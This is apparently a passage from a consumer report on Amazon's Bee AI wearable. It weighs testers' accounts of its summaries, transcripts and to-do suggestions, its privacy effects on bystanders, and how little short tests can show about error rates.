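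Even if Tom agrees, he may be thinking of meeting notes, not a searchable archive that Maya can link to Alexa. If he changes his mind later, he would have to ask Maya to delete his words because he can't open her account. Amazon probably couldn't delete them for him, because if the encryption works as Amazon claims, the company can't find his words among her transcripts.

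## What testers found in daily use

The only detailed account of Frontier in use so far seems to be by Siegler, a technology writer who bought his Bee on Amazon. He published it on October 25, 2026, ten days after Frontier's release, so he can't have worn the device for longer than that. He never names the model, but it was almost certainly a Frontier, because he gives the price as $75, while the Pioneer cost about $50 and Eclipse wasn't on sale when Frontier came out.

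Siegler was "honestly shocked" at how good it was. He praised the summaries, bullet points and suggested actions, and called the results "maybe not 100% accurate" but close enough to help him remember. He didn't count errors or mention battery life.

Siegler's best example is a dispute with a hotel that charged him for a bar drink he hadn't ordered. Bee had picked up his conversation with the bartender, and its summary matched his memory. This is a good use for the device, since few people take notes when they order drinks. But summaries leave things out, so the absence of a drink from one doesn't prove he never ordered it. The full transcript would be better evidence, if Bee picked up everything over the noise of the bar. Siegler doubts that the summary would stand up in court and thinks someone could probably manipulate one.

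He also writes that Bee can make a recording, which seems to conflict with Amazon's promise to delete all audio. He may mean the transcript.

Nobody seems to have published a test of Eclipse, probably because it had no release date at launch. There is therefore no independent evidence of how well it handles phone calls.

### Tests of the Pioneer

The other testers used the Pioneer, or a Bee that was almost certainly a Pioneer. Their accounts are still useful because all Bee devices share an app and a cloud service, but several date from 2025, and the software has changed since then.

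Victoria Song of The Verge wore a Pioneer for a month in 2025. She found that Bee sometimes produced "fanfiction" about her life, according to Al-Sibai's *New AI Gadget Records Your Entire Life and Then Lies to You*. Magid wore his much of the time for a few weeks and enjoyed it, with reservations. His column is undated, but he calls Zollo the chief executive and doesn't mention Amazon, so he probably wrote it before the acquisition became public in July 2025.

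LeadingAge Ohio's *Your Next AI Wearable Will Listen to Everything All the Time* (2025) reprints a Wired article whose writer wore a yellow Pioneer for a day at CES. Two other publications saw demonstrations at the same show, which are weaker evidence because a company chooses what to demonstrate. TechRadar's *I can't decide if I love or hate this always-listening AI assistant* (2025) is ambivalent. Android Authority's *I tried a new AI wearable at CES 2025* (2025) is more positive, but despite the title, its writer was still waiting for a Bee to use at home.

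The 2026 accounts are mostly favourable. Quinn, who approached Amazon's AI products as a sceptic, called Bee "distressingly, upsettingly good" in *Skeptic's hands-on review*. Technology journalist Joanna Stern wrote a book about handing parts of her life over to AI for a year, according to the Computer History Museum's *A Year With AI* (2026). A reader of the book reports that Stern found Bee a little creepy but useful.

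That reader had also bought a Bee, and started the thread *Any experiences with Bee Bracelet?* on a forum for Mac users. The device stopped working after two days, and recharging didn't revive it. Three weeks after the buyer asked for a refund or replacement, Bee was still "reviewing" the return and hadn't answered two further emails. One failure is too little evidence to judge how often the devices fail, especially since people with a working Bee have less reason to post. The slow return may matter less for Frontier, because Amazon sells it and the forum user, who bought directly from Bee, describes Amazon as extremely responsive about returns.

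The table covers the accounts with a known length of use.

| Account | Device | Length and setting | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegler, October 2026 | Almost certainly Frontier | Ten days at most, with family and at a hotel | Summaries, suggested actions, family members' names | Small inaccuracies, not described |
| Song, 2025, as told by Al-Sibai | Pioneer | A month of daily life | Captured much of what she said and did | False "memories" |
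| Magid, probably 2025 | Pioneer | Much of a few weeks | Most facts, reminders of the day | Television dialogue, some wrong facts |
| Wired, January 2025, reprinted by LeadingAge Ohio | Pioneer | One day at a trade show | To-do lists, readable summaries | No fault mentioned in the opening |
| Forum user, 2026 | Probably Pioneer | Two days | Seemed potentially useful | Stopped working |

### Transcripts and names

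The testers say the least about transcripts. Siegler and Magid both describe what Bee produced from their conversations, but neither compares a transcript with what people said. The clearest transcription fault is the problem Magid had with television, which happened only "on a few occasions".

Siegler reports that after a short set-up to learn his own voice, Bee identified his family members by name, although he hadn't given it samples of their voices. On the Pioneer, an earlier hands-on reviewer had to tap on part of a conversation to label a speaker.

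Siegler doesn't explain how Bee did this, but it probably got the names from the conversations. If Maya says "Thanks, Tom" and a second voice answers, a language model can guess that Speaker 2 is Tom, though it could be wrong if somebody else answered first. A family is also an easy case because the same few voices come up every day. Bee might do much worse in a meeting with eight strangers.

### Summaries and facts

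Android Authority's writer saw the daily memory that Bee wrote for co-founder Ethan Sutin on January 7, 2025, and dismissed it as "AI slop". The short version described a day "filled with preparations for the journey to CES". Magid's Pioneer wrote in the same style, summarizing "a varied and eventful day characterized by technology interactions, personal reflections" and travel planning, which could describe many of his days.

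Magid found the rest of the entry much better than its vague opening, with specific details that reminded him of almost everything he had done that Sunday. Android Authority's writer also liked the idea behind the daily memory and thought it would be much better than Google Calendar for working out where he had been on a past date. The padding is annoying, but users can skip it.

The "fanfiction" Song described is a more serious fault, because users can't skip a false memory unless they know it's false. Siegler's much happier account might mean Bee has improved since 2025. It might also mean he had less time to run into the same problem, since Song wore hers for at least three times as long.

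Magid and Siegler were both impressed by how much information Bee gathered about them. Bee had stored Magid's birthdate, the medicines he takes, and the less valuable fact that he puts laundry away. It also stored that he is interested in wearable technology, which it may have inferred partly from his conversations about Bee. Magid judged most of the facts correct and some wrong, but he didn't give numbers.

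### To-dos

Magid found Bee's suggestions "sometimes helpful", while Siegler thought the action items were very good. Wired's writer got personalised to-do lists after one day. These accounts offer little support for a feature that Amazon advertises prominently. Neither Magid nor Siegler describes a promise he would have forgotten without Bee.

Bee can turn casual remarks into to-dos. In Android Authority's example, someone says they really want to look into an African vacation, and Bee creates a task and schedules it for sometime soon. The speaker might appreciate the task, or might have just been making conversation. Bee now keeps suggested tasks separate until the user accepts them, so passing remarks don't clutter the list.

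People who struggle to remember or follow conversations might gain the most from Bee. Sutin told Magid that several people with memory problems, including some who had had a stroke, had written to say it helped them. This account deserves the same caution as the testimonials on Bee's website, because it comes from the company, and companies tend to share favorable feedback. There don't seem to be any independent accounts from users with hearing loss or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

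One forum user hoped Bee would help with an "aging memory" but had only two days to find out whether it did. Someone with ADHD might forget to review the suggestions every evening. Someone with hearing loss would have more trouble spotting a wrong word in a transcript, because they may not have heard what was said.

### How other people reacted

Nearly all the unease in these accounts comes from the testers or from people imagining the device. Siegler expects Bee to disturb some people and is unsure whether every big technology company will copy it or some places will ban it. He doesn't report what his family thought or whether the bartender knew about the device. Magid worries more about the people around him than about himself, but he doesn't describe anyone objecting.

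This may be because few people noticed. Wired's writer thought the "unsuspecting nearby humans" at CES probably took the Pioneer for a fitness tracker. That supports Jeff Williams's criticism to Bishop that the safeguards apply to the wearer and not the people nearby. A month without objections is therefore poor evidence that friends and colleagues accept Bee.

The forum replies are blunter. One person says their relatives would disown any family member who used an AI microphone to record the room, and adds, "They're right." Another already assumes that every conversation is being recorded and has Amazon Echo speakers throughout the house. Neither mentions meeting someone who was wearing a Bee, but a buyer whose relatives might object should probably talk to them before wearing one around them.

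### Faults that Bee may have fixed

The television problem is the fault most likely to have been fixed, because Sutin promised a fix. Siegler doesn't mention the problem, but he also doesn't say whether he watched television. Owners can check by leaving Frontier on during a drama and seeing whether the characters appear in the daily memory.

The vague writing may also have improved, since language models are much better than they were in early 2025 and Bee can put a newer one into its cloud service without changing the device. But T3's *Amazon is turning Bee's wearable into a proactive 'second brain'* lists only new features among the changes since Bee's eight-person team joined Amazon in September 2025, and new features don't necessarily reduce mistakes.

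The status of a plan to let Bee ignore other people's speech is less clear. Android Authority reported in January 2025 that users could already set Bee to do this, while Sutin told Magid that the company was still working on it. With this setting on, Bee would keep Maya's half of the budget conversation but lose Tom's promise. Siegler's story about the bartender suggests that Frontier listens to both sides of a conversation, at least as he had it set up.

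### What one person's test can show

A single tester can prove that a fault exists. Magid found a television programme among his conversations, which showed that Bee could mistake a drama for real life. One person can also judge whether the set-up is easy and the app pleasant to use, and can discover uses the company hadn't advertised, such as arguing about a bar bill.

Error rates are much harder to judge this way. Suppose a tester checks 30 summaries and finds them all correct. If Bee gets one summary in 20 wrong, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of this happening is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The tester could easily conclude that Bee is nearly perfect, even though at ten conversations a day it would write about 180 wrong summaries a year.

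That calculation also depends on the tester noticing every mistake. Testers can realistically do this in the first week, while they still remember the conversations well. Siegler could check the hotel summary against his memory because the dispute happened the same week. But people need Bee most for conversations they have half forgotten, and by then they can mistake a plausible error for a memory.

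Missing to-dos are even easier to overlook. Suppose a wearer makes 20 promises in a week and Bee suggests 18 tasks, of which 12 are real promises. Bee has caught only 60% of the promises (12 / 20), but a reviewer who checks only the suggestions would find a respectable two-thirds of them correct (12 / 18) and see no sign of the eight missed promises.

Ten days, or even a month, cannot show whether the benefit lasts. Technology writers have a professional reason to open the app every evening, but other users may lose the habit once the novelty fades. A fairer test would have people alternate between months with and without Bee, and count the commitments they missed in each.

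A buyer can run a smaller test at home by writing down each promise on paper for one week, as soon as the conversation ends and without looking at the app. The buyer can then compare the list with Bee's suggestions before the return period runs out.
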